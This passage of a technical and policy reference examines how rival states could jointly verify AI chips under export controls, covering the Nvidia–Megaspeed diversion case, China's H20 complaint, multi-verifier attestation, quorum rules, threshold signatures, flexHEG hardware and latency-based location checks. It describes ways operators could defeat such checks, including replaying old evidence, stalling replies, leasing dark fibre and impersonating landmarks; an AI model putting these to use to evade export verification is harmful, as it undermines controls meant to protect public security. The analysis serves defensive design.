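- It could obey a secret order. A government might require a company to hand over a customer's records, or to pass a particular chip, and forbid it to tell anyone. An auditor from the same country might be under the same ban. A foreign auditor might find a false verdict in the records but not the order behind it, and copying a customer's data need not change any verdict. Even ordinary legal demands can stay out of sight for a while. The public learned of Justice Department subpoenas to Nvidia, some of them months old, from an anonymous source in WKYU's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO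 Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

- It could lose everything in one breach. A single database would hold the location and condition of every enrolled chip, and a single key might sign every verdict. CSIS warns that chips that "call home" give attackers new openings for surveillance or sabotage. The Action Fund replies that location checks would use channels that already exist for attestation, which avoids new hardware but makes those channels more valuable to an attacker. An audit could find weak security before a breach and perhaps traces of the intruder afterwards. A verdict signed with a stolen key would look genuine unless the auditor also had the chip's evidence.

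Most of these audits depend on records that the operator keeps and could alter before the auditor arrives. The audits would be much more useful if an outside party held a copy of the records made at the time of each check.

### Megaspeed and the seller's conflict of interest

A vendor that finds diverted chips may have to stop selling to a good customer. The Action Fund says the industry opposes the Chip Security Act because companies profit from every chip they sell, wherever it ends up. The same incentive weakens the case for leaving the checks to companies.

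C4ADS linked $4.6 billion in hardware purchases to Megaspeed, a Singapore company and Nvidia customer, according to Tom's Hardware. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 over possible diversion to China and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* (2026). In June 2025, US agents and Singaporean authorities inspected a Megaspeed site, and Nvidia put the company on its "no-sell" list.

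Nvidia's public statements gave a different impression. In November 2025, Huang told Bloomberg that the company had found no diversion of its chips to China, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. In October 2026, a spokesman said Nvidia had thoroughly debunked the claims about Megaspeed the year before, according to Yeni Şafak's *China slams 'groundless' report of spying on Nvidia's Jensen Huang*. The public learned that Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its no-sell list in November 2026, when the Commerce and Justice departments issued a joint statement, according to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its 'no sell'*.

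At the hearing on 3 December, Huang publicly acknowledged for the first time that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China. He also said that Megaspeed had blocked some of Nvidia's inspections. Nvidia's staff got the impression that "they didn't want us to look at all the boxes", and Teter then put Megaspeed on the no-sell list. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips and was still investigating the company and its affiliates. According to IBTimes Australia's *Warren Accuses Jensen Huang of Lying to Investors*, he told Scott that he did not believe Megaspeed had diverted any chips.

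A search that the customer can restrict is little evidence of innocence. Huang's earlier claim to have counted every GPU covered Megaspeed's "deployments", so it may be true of the installed chips but omit those in unopened boxes. Attestation would not have closed this gap, because a boxed chip has no power and cannot respond to a verifier.

These facts do not establish that Megaspeed smuggled chips or that Nvidia covered it up. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and the Justice Department's investigation is open. IBTimes UK's *'I Think You Sold Out Your Country'* (2026) notes that the allegations at the hearing are not findings of criminal wrongdoing. WKYU's anonymous source said that investigators do not view Nvidia as a target. Nvidia also gave up a customer worth billions, although only after investigators had asked for its records. The case is stronger evidence about disclosure, because for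 17 months Nvidia's public statements did not reveal that it had stopped selling to Megaspeed, or why.

The government was slower to impose its own restrictions. The Commerce Department added Megaspeed to its Entity List, a trade blacklist, on 23 November 2026, according to *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that his department, the Pentagon, the State Department and the US Trade Representative had supported the listing for months, according to UA.News' *China warns US against new chip export restrictions*. Secrecy does not explain the delay well, since Megaspeed had known about the inquiry since the June 2025 inspection. House Democrats are now investigating whether Nvidia influenced the Commerce Department's handling of the case. If it did, moving the verifier from Nvidia to the department would not remove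 the conflict of interest.

### China's complaint about the H20

In July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to stay below US export limits. Washington had just allowed sales to resume after stopping them in April. According to Thubron's *Nvidia says no backdoors, kill switches, or spyware in its chips*, the regulator said American experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips had mature technology for "tracking and positioning" and "remote shutdown". BusinessLIVE's *Nvidia urges US against location verification, reiterates its chips have no backdoors* (2025) connects the summons with proposals in Washington to require tracking functions in exported chips, none of which had become a rule.

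Nvidia denied the allegations. Its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in a post published in English and Chinese that the chips contained no backdoors (hidden ways around normal security controls), kill switches or spyware. The company also urged US policymakers not to require backdoors or kill switches, which it called a gift to hackers. Attestation cannot settle such a dispute, because a regulator that suspects Nvidia of approving a backdoor would learn nothing from a chip passing the check.

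Nvidia's sales to China have not recovered. In December 2025, the United States approved exports of the more powerful H200. Beijing called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent to assess their demand while it considered limits on the chip's use, according to Asianet Newsable's *Elizabeth Warren Demands Nvidia CEO Testify*. In August 2026, Nvidia reported that it had sold only a small quantity to China because the Chinese government restricts such sales, according to Gândul's *Cea mai valoroasă companie de cipuri din lume, Nvidia*, a Romanian report based on Associated Press coverage. By mid-November, Nvidia had stopped shipping its licensed Hopper data-centre chips to China, including the H200, according to Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump's chip remarks*.

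It is unclear whether Beijing objects to the checks themselves or to American control of them. The wording of the H20 complaint suggests that it objects to the checks, since the complaint was about functions inside the chip. A military user would not want a chip to reveal its location to anyone, including a neutral operator.

Other evidence concerns who operates the backend. According to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*, the Chinese Foreign Ministry described the US extension of its licensing rules to five more countries in November 2026 as "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning that one state applies its law outside its own borders. Huizenga's amendment has a similar imbalance, because it would exempt chips in the United States and entitle only the US government to the results.

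American allies have similar worries about control. CSIS reports that Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying the F-35 fighter jet, partly because of rising costs and partly because its embedded software could give the United States control over it. CSIS draws a second parallel with the Clipper chip, a US plan in the 1990s to put encryption hardware in devices and give the government access to the keys. European and Asian companies responded by marketing alternatives.

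The Action Fund rejects the comparison with the Clipper chip because location checks would not read anyone's data and companies would control the process. This is a good answer to the fear of eavesdropping, but not to the F-35 concern about depending on another state's software.

Beijing may also want fewer American chips regardless of who checks them. Asianet Newsable describes the possible limits on the H200 as part of an effort to rely less on US hardware. On 4 December 2026, the Foreign Ministry said China opposes turning economic and technological issues into political and security ones, according to JawaPos' *Pemerintah Tiongkok Respons Kesaksian Jensen Huang, Tolak Isu Teknologi Jadi Keamanan*. A verifier network would not address either concern.

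Offering China its own verifier and the right to check chips in the United States on the same terms would help show whether it objects to the operator or to the checks themselves. A refusal would suggest that it objects to the checks or wants no American chips at all. The Chip Security Act includes no such offer. Its purpose is to keep advanced chips out of China, so Beijing would have little reason to cooperate even if the operator were neutral. Who runs the verifier probably matters more to countries that want American chips but do not want to report to Washington, and it would matter to China under a treaty that also limited the United States.

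## How could rival states check the same chip?

A state can check a chip's signed evidence as well when a rival passes it on as when it comes straight from the chip, because any change to the contents would break the signature. The state needs the same certificates, revocation response and reference values as any other verifier, and the random number that the chip had to sign.

If American and Chinese officials checked the same evidence and disagreed, each government could still act on its own conclusion. States need a joint verdict only when the result triggers a shared consequence. For example, if a treaty stopped chip deliveries to any data centre that failed a check, suppliers would need one answer.

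A rival state can't alter evidence, but it can delay it, withhold it or never ask for it. Who has that power depends on how the states arrange the checks.

### Separate checks, shared collection and joint verdicts

In the simplest arrangement, every state checks the chip separately. Each sends the chip its own random number, receives its own evidence and keeps its own record. A state relies on the others only for access to the chip.

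The data centre's work grows with the number of states checking its chips. If seven states each checked 10,000 chips a day, it would have to answer 70,000 requests instead of 10,000. Zhang, Labiod and colleagues (2024), in *Handling Multiple Verifiers in the RATS Architecture*, describe data centres where one device might face hundreds of verifiers, and warn that producing evidence for each could be prohibitive. States that check at different times may also honestly reach different verdicts, because the operator may have updated the firmware in between.

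Separate checks also expose the inspected state to more foreign servers. *Privacy Framework for Remote ATtestation procedureS* (Ounsworth and Tschofenig, 2026) discusses "coercive uses" of attestation, in which a malicious verifier or relying party extracts information that the device's owner would not otherwise disclose. Its examples include stable identifiers and device fingerprints. Each state that can query the chips directly could try to extract such information.

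Under shared collection, one service challenges the chip once and sends a copy of the evidence to every state's verifier. Because all the states judge the same evidence, any difference in their verdicts must come from their rules, their reference values, an error or bad faith.

The collecting service needs little trust because it cannot forge a reply. Even the inspected state could run it, as long as the others knew which chips should report and treated a missing reply as a failure. The main drawback is the loss of privacy. An ordinary signature covers the whole report, so the service cannot remove sensitive fields without invalidating the signature, and every member sees the full evidence.

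After the verifiers check the evidence, a quorum of them can sign a single joint verdict. This step can be added to either arrangement. A relying party, such as an international licensing office, can then act on the verdict without weighing each verifier's opinion. A state that disagrees can still keep its copy of the evidence and publish its objections.

| Arrangement | Requests each chip answers | What a state must trust others to do | When verifiers disagree |
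|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks | One for each state | Allow access to the chip | Each state acts on its own verdict |
| Shared collection | One | Forward every reply promptly | Each state acts on its own verdict |
| Joint verdict, using shared collection | One | Forward replies, and vote honestly in sufficient numbers | The quorum rule decides |

### What the IETF drafts cover

Computer scientists have also criticised single verifiers for reasons unrelated to geopolitics. In *Teamwork Makes TEE Work*, Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2024) at Shanghai Jiao Tong University examined attestation for trusted execution environments, the protected areas of a processor that run sensitive code. Existing designs rely on one secret key and one centralised verifier, which they consider brittle against advanced attacks.

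Engineers at the IETF have written two drafts about attestation with several verifiers, neither intended for rival governments. The 2024 draft by Zhang and colleagues is closer to what rival states would need. In it, a relying party sends the chip one random number, forwards the chip's evidence to several verifiers and combines their answers. Zhang and colleagues mention a majority vote as one option, but leave the relying party to choose how to combine the answers.

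The draft also describes how a chip's operator could hide a failed check, which matters more between rivals than inside a company. In the passport pattern, the operator collects the verdicts and presents them, so an operator with one pass and one failure can show only the pass. In the background-check pattern, a relying party can cheat in a similar way by choosing the verifier that gives the answer it wants. Requiring several named verifiers to answer prevents both.

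The draft, which expired in April 2025, also proposes a "verifier manager" that would recommend verifiers to relying parties and lower the reputation of any that often returned a minority result. That makes sense if dissent usually means a malfunction, but it would not suit rival states. The lone dissenter might be the only one reporting a violation, and the manager would steer relying parties away from it.

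The IETF's working group on attestation has since adopted a different draft, *Remote Attestation with Multiple Verifiers* (2026), by Deshpande, Zhang and colleagues. It divides the work by component because an AI server contains processors and accelerators from several suppliers, and one verifier may not have reference values for all of them. In one basic pattern, a lead verifier splits the evidence, sends each part to a specialist and combines the results. In the other, the evidence passes along a chain of verifiers that each add a result.

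Both patterns assume that the verifiers "fully trust each other", so rivals could not use them unchanged. Deshpande and colleagues call the lead verifier a single point of failure, because it could approve malicious devices if compromised. In a chain, any compromised member could block the process or insert false results. Deshpande and colleagues also argue that dividing the evidence can protect privacy, since no verifier sees all of it. Rival states would lose this benefit if each insisted on seeing everything.

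Some of the draft's requirements would still be useful to a verifier network. Each verifier must sign its result. If a component has signed its own evidence, the specialist can check that signature directly instead of relying on the lead verifier. The draft also shows that engineers from competing companies can work on a common format. Its authors come from Arm, Huawei's French subsidiary and the German research institute Fraunhofer SIT, and an Nvidia engineer contributed. The draft is informational, and its May 2026 version was due to expire on 6 November.

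### One challenge from everyone's random numbers

Shared collection makes it possible to pass off old evidence as new. Suppose an ally of the inspected state runs the collecting service. On Monday the service picks a random number and passes it to the data centre, where the chip signs it while running approved firmware. On Friday the service announces the number as new and forwards Monday's evidence. The operator may have changed the firmware or shipped the chip abroad in the meantime, but the signature is still valid and the number still matches.

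The two IETF drafts deal with freshness by trusting someone. In the 2024 draft the relying party chooses the number, and in the 2026 draft a lead verifier, or the first verifier in the chain, enforces freshness for the rest. Rivals can avoid this by building one challenge from all their numbers:

1. Each state's verifier generates a random number and sends it to the collecting service.
2. The service puts the numbers in an agreed order and computes a hash of the whole list.
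3. The chip receives this hash as its nonce and signs it with its measurements.
4. The service sends every state the evidence and the full list of numbers.
5. Each state confirms that its own number is on the list, recomputes the hash and compares the result with the nonce in the evidence.

Nobody could have computed the hash before a given state released its number, so that state knows the chip signed after the release and before the evidence arrived. This holds even if every other party colluded, so no state has to trust another about when the chip signed. The chip needs no modification if the hash has the length it expects, because it still receives a single number.

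The states should hash the numbers rather than add them. With addition, the last state to contribute could see the others' numbers and choose its own so that the total matched an old challenge, allowing a replay. A hash prevents this because nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen output.

A state could also stall the process by never sending a number. The others could set a deadline and proceed without it. The absent state would have no assurance of freshness for that round, but the others would not be affected.

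A patent text titled *REMOTE ATTESTATION* describes a similar idea, in which a device sends one set of signed measurements to many verifiers that have each supplied a nonce. Each verifier also receives a second nonce and a "witness" value computed from that nonce and the verifier's own. The witness could let a verifier confirm that its nonce was included without seeing everyone else's. That would save data if there were hundreds of verifiers, but for seven states, sending the full list of nonces is simpler.

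### How many verifiers must agree?

A majority vote works well if verifiers make occasional, unrelated mistakes. But among rival states, an ally of the inspected state may pass a bad chip and an opponent may fail a good one. The quorum rule below, which is this reference's own arithmetic, allows for both.

Suppose a chip passes when at least *k* verifiers sign a pass. The verifiers fall into three groups:

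- *a* verifiers belong to the inspected state or its allies. In the worst case, they sign a pass whatever the evidence shows.
- *b* verifiers belong to states hostile to the inspected state. In the worst case, they never sign.
- *c* verifiers are neutral and follow the evidence, except that up to *f* of them may make a mistake, be offline, or give in to bribery or pressure.

A bad chip can collect at most *a* + *f* signatures, from the allies and the faulty neutrals. To block a false pass, the quorum must be larger than that:

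*k* ≥ *a* + *f* + 1

A good chip can count on *a* + *c* − *f* signatures, from the allies and the reliable neutrals. To block an unfair refusal, the quorum must be no larger than that:

*k* ≤ *a* + *c* − *f*

Both conditions can hold only if *a* + *f* + 1 is no greater than *a* + *c* − *f*, which simplifies to:

*c* ≥ 2*f* + 1

In a network with two verifiers from each of two rival blocs and three neutral verifiers, one neutral may fail. A bad chip could then get three signatures, two from one bloc and one from the faulty neutral, so the quorum must be at least 2 + 1 + 1 = 4. A good chip is sure of only four signatures, two from the other bloc and two from the working neutrals, so the quorum can be at most 2 + 3 − 1 = 4. The rule is therefore four of seven.

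| Allies (*a*) | Opponents (*b*) | Neutrals (*c*) | Faulty neutrals (*f*) | Lowest safe *k* | Highest safe *k* | Workable rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | None |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 of 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | None |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 of 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 of 7 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 of 9 |

Two rival states have no workable signing rule between themselves. If one signature is enough, the inspected state can approve its own chips, and if both are required, its rival can block every chip. They could add a neutral party and require two of three signatures, but the neutral party would then decide every disputed case, and the rule would fail if that party failed.

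The number of hostile verifiers does not affect either limit. In the four-of-seven example, the two allies may always sign, so the result depends on whether two of the three neutrals do. A bloc therefore gains little by adding its own verifiers, and the rivals would do better to look for neutrals that both accept. That may be difficult, because a country that buys accelerators from American companies might hesitate to vote against Washington, and one that depends on trade with China might hesitate to vote against Beijing.

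If the blocs have different numbers of verifiers, the quorum may need to depend on whose chip is being inspected, because allies and opponents swap roles. Suppose one bloc has three verifiers, the other has one, and there are three neutrals, one of which may fail (*f* = 1). The quorum must be five when the larger bloc's chip is inspected and three when the smaller bloc's is. A single quorum would work for both only if the number of neutrals were at least 2*f* + 1 plus the difference in size between the blocs. Here that means five neutrals and a quorum of five out of nine verifiers.

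The arithmetic assumes that verifiers fail independently and that no more than *f* of them fail. Three neutrals that run the same faulty software, or receive the same false reference values from a manufacturer, could all be wrong at once. They would be safer using checking software written by different teams, but shared reference values are harder to replace.

### Turning votes into one signature

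The verifiers could attach four separate signatures to a verdict for the relying party to count, or they could use a threshold signature, which is valid only if enough of them took part. In a threshold scheme, the verifiers hold shares of one signing key. Any *k* of them can combine partial signatures into a single valid one, but a smaller group cannot. The relying party then needs only one public key. The verifiers must generate the shares together, because anyone who created the whole key and split it into shares could keep a copy and sign alone.

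Baird, Garg and colleagues extend this to multiverse threshold signatures, in which each "universe" has its own signers, voting weights and threshold. A signer can belong to several universes, and its key stays the same size however many it joins. This would suit unequal blocs, since a network could set a different threshold for chips in each bloc.

In many threshold schemes, the finished signature does not reveal which verifiers took part. This could protect a small neutral state from retaliation, but would make it harder to identify a verifier that had signed a false pass. Separate signatures identify each signer, and four of them add little data.

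### What treaty researchers propose

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, examines how states could check each other's compliance with AI agreements. The Oxford-based project makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions, for example that militaries will use AI for secret work and that treaties may have to cover it. Its "Verifier" is the inspecting state, not a server.

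Under a licensing system, a chip needs remote permission to run at full capability. If the inspected state controlled the system, it could leave the agreement and keep its chips working. If the inspecting state controlled it, the inspected state could lose full use of its chips by leaving, but the inspecting state would have power over a rival's hardware. Several parties could instead share the power to grant licences, using cryptography and a voting rule, in an arrangement close to a quorum.

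Harack and colleagues point out that requiring consensus gives every key holder a veto and makes each place where a key is stored a security risk for the inspected state. If a licence needs five keys in five locations, destroying one of them stops all future licences. They conclude that states must seriously consider rules short of consensus, but do not develop one. The four-of-seven rule is one candidate. It would survive the loss of a neutral's key, but not a second failure.

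Their proposals also use several checkers for a data centre's network traffic. Special equipment would record commitments, cryptographic fingerprints that bind the operator to the data without revealing it. If the parties trust no single device, two or more independently designed systems could record the same traffic, with only the inspected state's system keeping the readable data. Harack and colleagues suggest that three systems, one each from the inspecting state, the inspected state and a credible third party, could alert everyone when their commitments differ.

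Calculations by Scher and Thiergart in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* indicate that running a trained model needs very little bandwidth to the outside world, so monitoring equipment could be slower than normal network hardware. The calculations do not settle whose equipment should be used or who should receive its output.

Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre for checks on sensitive data. A third-party state or an international institution would run it, and the inspecting and inspected states would both examine and monitor it. In normal operation, nothing would enter or leave unless both states agreed. The inspected state would send encrypted records of its computations, and the inspecting state would send its tests. Both would see the results, and the facility would then delete the data. Each side might keep the right to wipe the computers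 if it feared an attack.

A verifier network could run its joint checks in such a building. A single site would have some of the weaknesses of a single backend, because the host could threaten to close it. For that reason, Harack and colleagues suggest several sites in different countries. They also warn that building even one site raises security problems with no publicly known robust solutions, and that mutual inspection would make these problems harder to solve. Checking ordinary attestation evidence is much easier, since each state can do it on its own computers.

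The paper compares direct verification, in which a state or international body examines another state's activities itself, with indirect verification through domestic regulators or visiting teams of experts. Inspecting states are likely to prefer direct checks, which give more reliable information, while inspected states are likely to prefer an intermediary that protects their secrets. The paper assumes direct verification only for convenience, and takes no position on which approach is better, who should run the checks, or whether an international institution is desirable.

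### Putting the third party on the chip

Another proposal, called flexHEG, would build the trusted third party into the hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes placing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip called a guarantee processor. This processor sits between the AI chip and everything outside the enclosure, reads the data and instructions that pass through, and signs claims about them. For instance, it could confirm that a company trained a model with less than a set amount of computing, without revealing the exact figure.

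Nvidia's current attestation cannot support such a claim. The proposed device would erase its signing key if someone tampered with the enclosure. Its processor could also enforce rules set by anyone from the chip's owner "up to a quorum of states". No such device is in production, and Petrie and colleagues expect that early versions may have to compromise on security and on how complex their rules can be.

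Rival states would have to agree on who builds the hardware that checks the chip. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests that each of two blocs could design and make its own guarantee processor to the same specification. Every output would pass through both processors, and the device would lock if the results differed. A hidden backdoor in one processor would be useless without a matching fault in the other. A third country could trust the device as long as it believed the blocs would not collude. The blocs would still need an enclosure that both trusted, or perhaps several nested ones, to protect the part that compares the outputs.

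Under a two-of-two rule, the processors of both rival blocs must approve a chip. This stops either bloc from falsely passing a chip on its own, but either could build a processor that disagrees on purpose and locks the other's chips. The alarm that Harack and colleagues propose for network equipment is safer here, because a mismatch starts an investigation instead of stopping work.

Aarne and Petrie also suggest different voting rules for different decisions. In their basic design, every "approver" (a major state or a group of smaller states acting together) must sign any firmware update that changes the rules. Unanimity protects each approver from rules aimed at its own industry, but it also lets any one of them block a change. Each update would expire after a set period, such as three months, and the devices would then lock. An approver that had secretly found a way around the controls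 on its own chips could therefore disable everyone else's by refusing to sign. To prevent this, a majority could extend the current version when the approvers fail to agree on a new one.

As an alternative, they consider a vote in which *k* of *n* members must agree. They expect major states to demand enough votes to block a decision alone, and put that number at *n* − *k*, but it should be *n* − *k* + 1. With seven votes and a threshold of four, three opponents still leave four votes in favour, so it takes four to block.

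One proposal for licences that keep a chip running is that a signature from any one of several major states could be enough. A chip could then be disabled only if all of them refused to sign. This rule is meant to prevent abuse and does that well, but it would be poor at detecting violations, because a major state could license its own chips.

Several states would need to oversee the factory too. Aarne and Petrie propose that staff from each major bloc watch production, that finished chips go to randomly chosen testing facilities, and that inspectors examine about one chip in 1,000 in detail. If someone slipped 1,000 compromised chips into production, the inspectors would have a 63 per cent chance of picking at least one. By the same formula, the chance would be only about 10 per cent for 100 compromised chips. Random sampling therefore protects better against large-scale evasion than against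 a theft that needs only a few compromised chips, such as copying a powerful model.

They leave open whether an international body, each key member state independently, or both would do the overseeing. It is also unsettled who would receive the signed claims. Petrie and colleagues write that users could prove whatever they choose or whatever "authorities" ask them to, and Aarne and Petrie mention requests from "various governments or other entities". Several states could check these claims by the same methods as ordinary evidence, including the combined challenge. They might have more trouble agreeing on who receives copies, because a claim about what a chip computed can reveal far more than a list of its firmware.

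## Who could measure a chip's location if the parties distrust one another?

Several states can check the same signed evidence, but Nvidia's evidence contains no location. A state that wants to know where a chip is must measure the location itself or rely on someone else's measurement. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (Brass and Aarne, 2024), written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposed timing how long a chip takes to answer a server at a known place. Brass and Aarne adapted a method that researchers had developed mainly to check where cloud companies store data.

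They considered satellite positioning, which is far more precise, but advised against relying on it alone. Data-centre walls can block the signal, and researchers have built equipment for about $200 that fakes GPS positions.

### From delay to distance

The landmark sends the chip a random number and starts a clock. The chip signs the number with a key that only it holds and sends the signature back. The landmark stops the clock when the reply arrives and checks the signature. No signal travels faster than light, so the elapsed time limits how far away the chip can be:

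*d* ≤ *v* × *t* / 2

Here *d* is the distance, *t* the round-trip time and *v* the speed of the signal. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km in a millisecond, so each millisecond of round-trip time corresponds to a distance of up to 100 km. At the speed of light in a vacuum, the limit is 150 km.

An operator can delay a chip's reply but cannot make it travel faster than light. A quick reply therefore proves that the chip is near the server, while a slow one may mean that the chip is far away or that its operator is stalling. AI Frontiers points out that stalling produces a suspiciously wide range of possible locations, which could prompt regulators to investigate.

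The measured time also includes the time the chip spends signing, so 5 ms of signing would raise the distance limit by 500 km in fibre. To avoid this, the chip could reply at once with a random number it had kept secret, then sign both numbers after the clock stops.

Suppose a landmark in Singapore times a reply from a chip that its owner has declared to be near Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km away. The round trip would take 3 ms through perfectly straight fibre, but cables bend and network equipment adds delay. The reply takes 10 ms, so the chip is within 1,000 km of Singapore if the signal travelled through fibre. The table uses approximate straight-line distances.

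| Place | Distance from Singapore | Fastest reply in fibre | Fastest reply in a vacuum | Possible after a 10 ms reply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuala Lumpur | 300 km | 3 ms | 2 ms | Yes |
| Jakarta | 900 km | 9 ms | 6 ms | Yes |
| Bangkok | 1,400 km | 14 ms | 9 ms | Only over a link faster than fibre |
| Hainan, southern China | 2,000 km | 20 ms | 13 ms | No |
| Shanghai | 3,800 km | 38 ms | 25 ms | No |

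The reply rules out Hainan and the Chinese mainland, which is what an export office wants to know. It does not show that the chip is in Malaysia, because a chip in Jakarta could answer just as quickly. If a landmark in Kuala Lumpur received a reply within 1 ms, the chip would be within 100 km of that city. If the reply to Singapore took 40 ms, the chip could be in Kuala Lumpur or Shanghai.

Brass and Aarne worked through a similar case with real delays between data centres. A signal took 4.665 ms one way between Tokyo and a landmark in Osaka, which puts the chip within 933 km of the landmark and excludes China. From Shanghai it took 24.24 ms, which gives a limit of 4,848 km, so the owner of a chip there could not show that it was outside China. Delays over ordinary internet routes can be a very misleading guide to distance. They report that a round trip from Seoul takes about as long to Shanghai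 as to Bratislava, which is nine times further away.

If the landmark assumes that signals travel at the speed of light in fibre, an operator with a laser or radio link could make a chip appear up to a third closer than it is. Assuming the speed of light in a vacuum prevents this, but makes many chips with honest operators seem too far away. Brass and Aarne think this could happen in more than half of cases.

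A follow-up document, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips*, drew on interviews with seven professors, mostly computer scientists. It proposes that landmarks time one another to learn what delays are normal, then set a maximum distance for each delay that covers about 95 per cent of these measurements. This gives smaller circles than the physical limit, but an operator could defeat the method by leasing dark fibre, which is spare cable without the detours and congestion of the public internet. Brass and Aarne estimate that a line between Kaliningrad in Russia and Gdansk in Poland, about 100 km apart, would cost between $7,800 and $117,000 a month. Rival states would probably do better using the physical limit, since neither could claim that the other had adjusted it.

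### One landmark's word

A state that receives a copy of the chip's reply can check that the chip signed the landmark's number, but not how long the reply took, because that figure comes from the landmark's clock. The landmark's owner could report 3 ms when the clock showed 40 ms. The state also has to rely on the owner for the landmark's position. If an owner registered a landmark in Singapore but ran it in Shenzhen, a chip in Shenzhen would appear to be in Singapore.

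Other states can time the chip again from their own landmarks, but they cannot recheck the earlier measurement. If the results differ, the chip may have moved in between.

Publishing the timings lets others repeat the calculation, but they must still trust the probes that took the measurements. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* describes tests with RIPE Atlas, a public network of measurement probes at registered positions. The authors recorded an identifier for each measurement so that others could fetch the timings. In one test, one of 169 probes reported a time that was physically impossible from its registered position, and the authors discarded it because it disagreed with the rest.

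Alternatively, the chip could time replies from the landmarks itself and include the result in its signed evidence, which every state could check. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, Scott Best of the chip-technology company Rambus warns that a private data centre could then impersonate the landmarks from nearby. He says the landmarks should authenticate their messages to prevent this.

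With that method, the states would have to trust the chip's clock and the manufacturer's firmware. A dishonest landmark owner could also give its signing key to the chip's operator, who could then impersonate the landmark. Brass and Aarne note that precise timekeeping on the chip raises its own security problems, and suggest relying on the landmark's clock if these are too hard to solve.

Manufacturers and agencies such as the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) have been named as candidates to check chip locations. Rival states might accept neither, so whether they trusted a timing measurement would depend on who owned the landmark server that took it.

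### The host state runs every nearby landmark

If the host state, where the chip is supposed to be, owns every landmark within a few hundred kilometres, it can make any chip appear to be on its territory by reporting a falsely short time. The chip could be on another continent, as long as it signed the number.

Landmarks further away would probably not expose a false declaration. If a chip declared in Malaysia were secretly in Shanghai, a landmark in Tokyo could receive its reply in about 20 ms, which would prove the declaration false. But the operator could hold every reply to Tokyo until 60 ms had passed, a plausible time for a chip in Malaysia, so the lie would show only if the operator answered too quickly by mistake.

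A manufacturer could lie in the same way if it owned all the landmarks, as Nvidia would if it were the only party to use its timing servers.

### A rival runs a landmark in a neutral neighbour

If a rival owned the Singapore landmark in the example, the host could no longer shorten the reported time. The host could still delay or block replies, but then the chip would fail to prove that it was nearby.

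The rival could lie in the other direction, by adding 30 ms to an honest reply and accusing the host of moving the chip. The host could then invite a third state to time the chip from a nearby landmark, and one quick reply would disprove the accusation to anyone who trusted that state. A false accusation is easier to expose than a false short time, which an honest landmark can seldom disprove. For a state that wants to catch diversion, one nearby landmark that it trusts is enough, no matter who owns the others.

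A neutral neighbour is not always close enough to measure a chip's location. Brass and Aarne require a landmark's circle, the area where the chip could be, to be too small to reach the nearest forbidden place. That is easy for Malaysia, which is far from China. But a landmark in Gdansk that had to exclude Kaliningrad would need a reply within 1 ms, even assuming signals travel only at fibre speed.

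A treaty that limited China or the United States would be harder to check from outside. A chip in Beijing would need at least about 9.5 ms to reply to a server in Seoul. Shanghai and Osaka are both close enough to Seoul to produce the same delay, so the timing would not show whether the chip was in China, let alone at its declared site.

The neutral state, or anyone who broke into the landmark, could also falsify the results. Brass and Aarne cite a study in which attackers who manipulated a third of the landmarks moved a device's estimated position by about 700 km.

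### Rivals place sealed landmarks on each other's territory

Two rivals could solve the distance problem by hosting each other's landmarks, much as some states host stations that monitor their compliance with arms-control treaties. The owner would control the landmark's software, and the host would control the building, power and cables.

The host could open the server, copy its signing key and set up an impostor beside a diverted chip. Brass and Aarne warn that physical attacks are easier when landmarks are on an adversary's territory. An enclosure that erased the key when opened would make this harder, because the landmark would stop responding and its owner would notice. The flexHEG design would protect AI chips in the same way. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that a version for checking location would take one to two years to develop and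 another year to mass-produce and fit to existing chips. A few dozen landmarks would need far fewer enclosures than the chips would.

The follow-up to Brass and Aarne's report suggests running landmarks in secure enclaves that attest to their software. Attestation would reveal a changed program, but not that the host had moved the server to another building while it was running. To detect a move, the owner could place several landmarks in the country and regularly measure how long they take to reply to one another. If the host moved one, its replies to the others would arrive late, and the host could not speed them up. Visits from the owner's inspectors would help determine whether the landmark had moved or the network was slow.

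The owner could falsify times too, and the host might suspect a rival of using its sealed box to spy. Both problems shrink if the two states agree on the software, examine identical machines and let the host read all the traffic, which would consist only of random numbers, signatures and times. The host could then check the landmark's attestation before connecting it, and the check would fail if the owner had altered the program. Both states would still depend on the maker of the landmark's processor, which certifies the processor's key.

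### Several landmarks measure and publish together

Landmarks that belong to different states could all time a chip's replies within the same few minutes. In the design described in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, the chip contacts one landmark, which passes the chip's network address to the others. Each landmark then times the chip repeatedly, typically 20 times, and keeps the shortest result, because congestion and stalling can only lengthen a delay. The landmarks sign their distance estimates and share them with each other.

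*Location Verification for AI Chips* recommends a published method for combining landmarks' estimates that stays accurate even if some landmarks are compromised. Carleton University developed Client Presence Verification, in which three verifiers measure delays to a device to confirm that it lies inside the triangle they form. The verifiers must surround the device, which might require several countries to cooperate.

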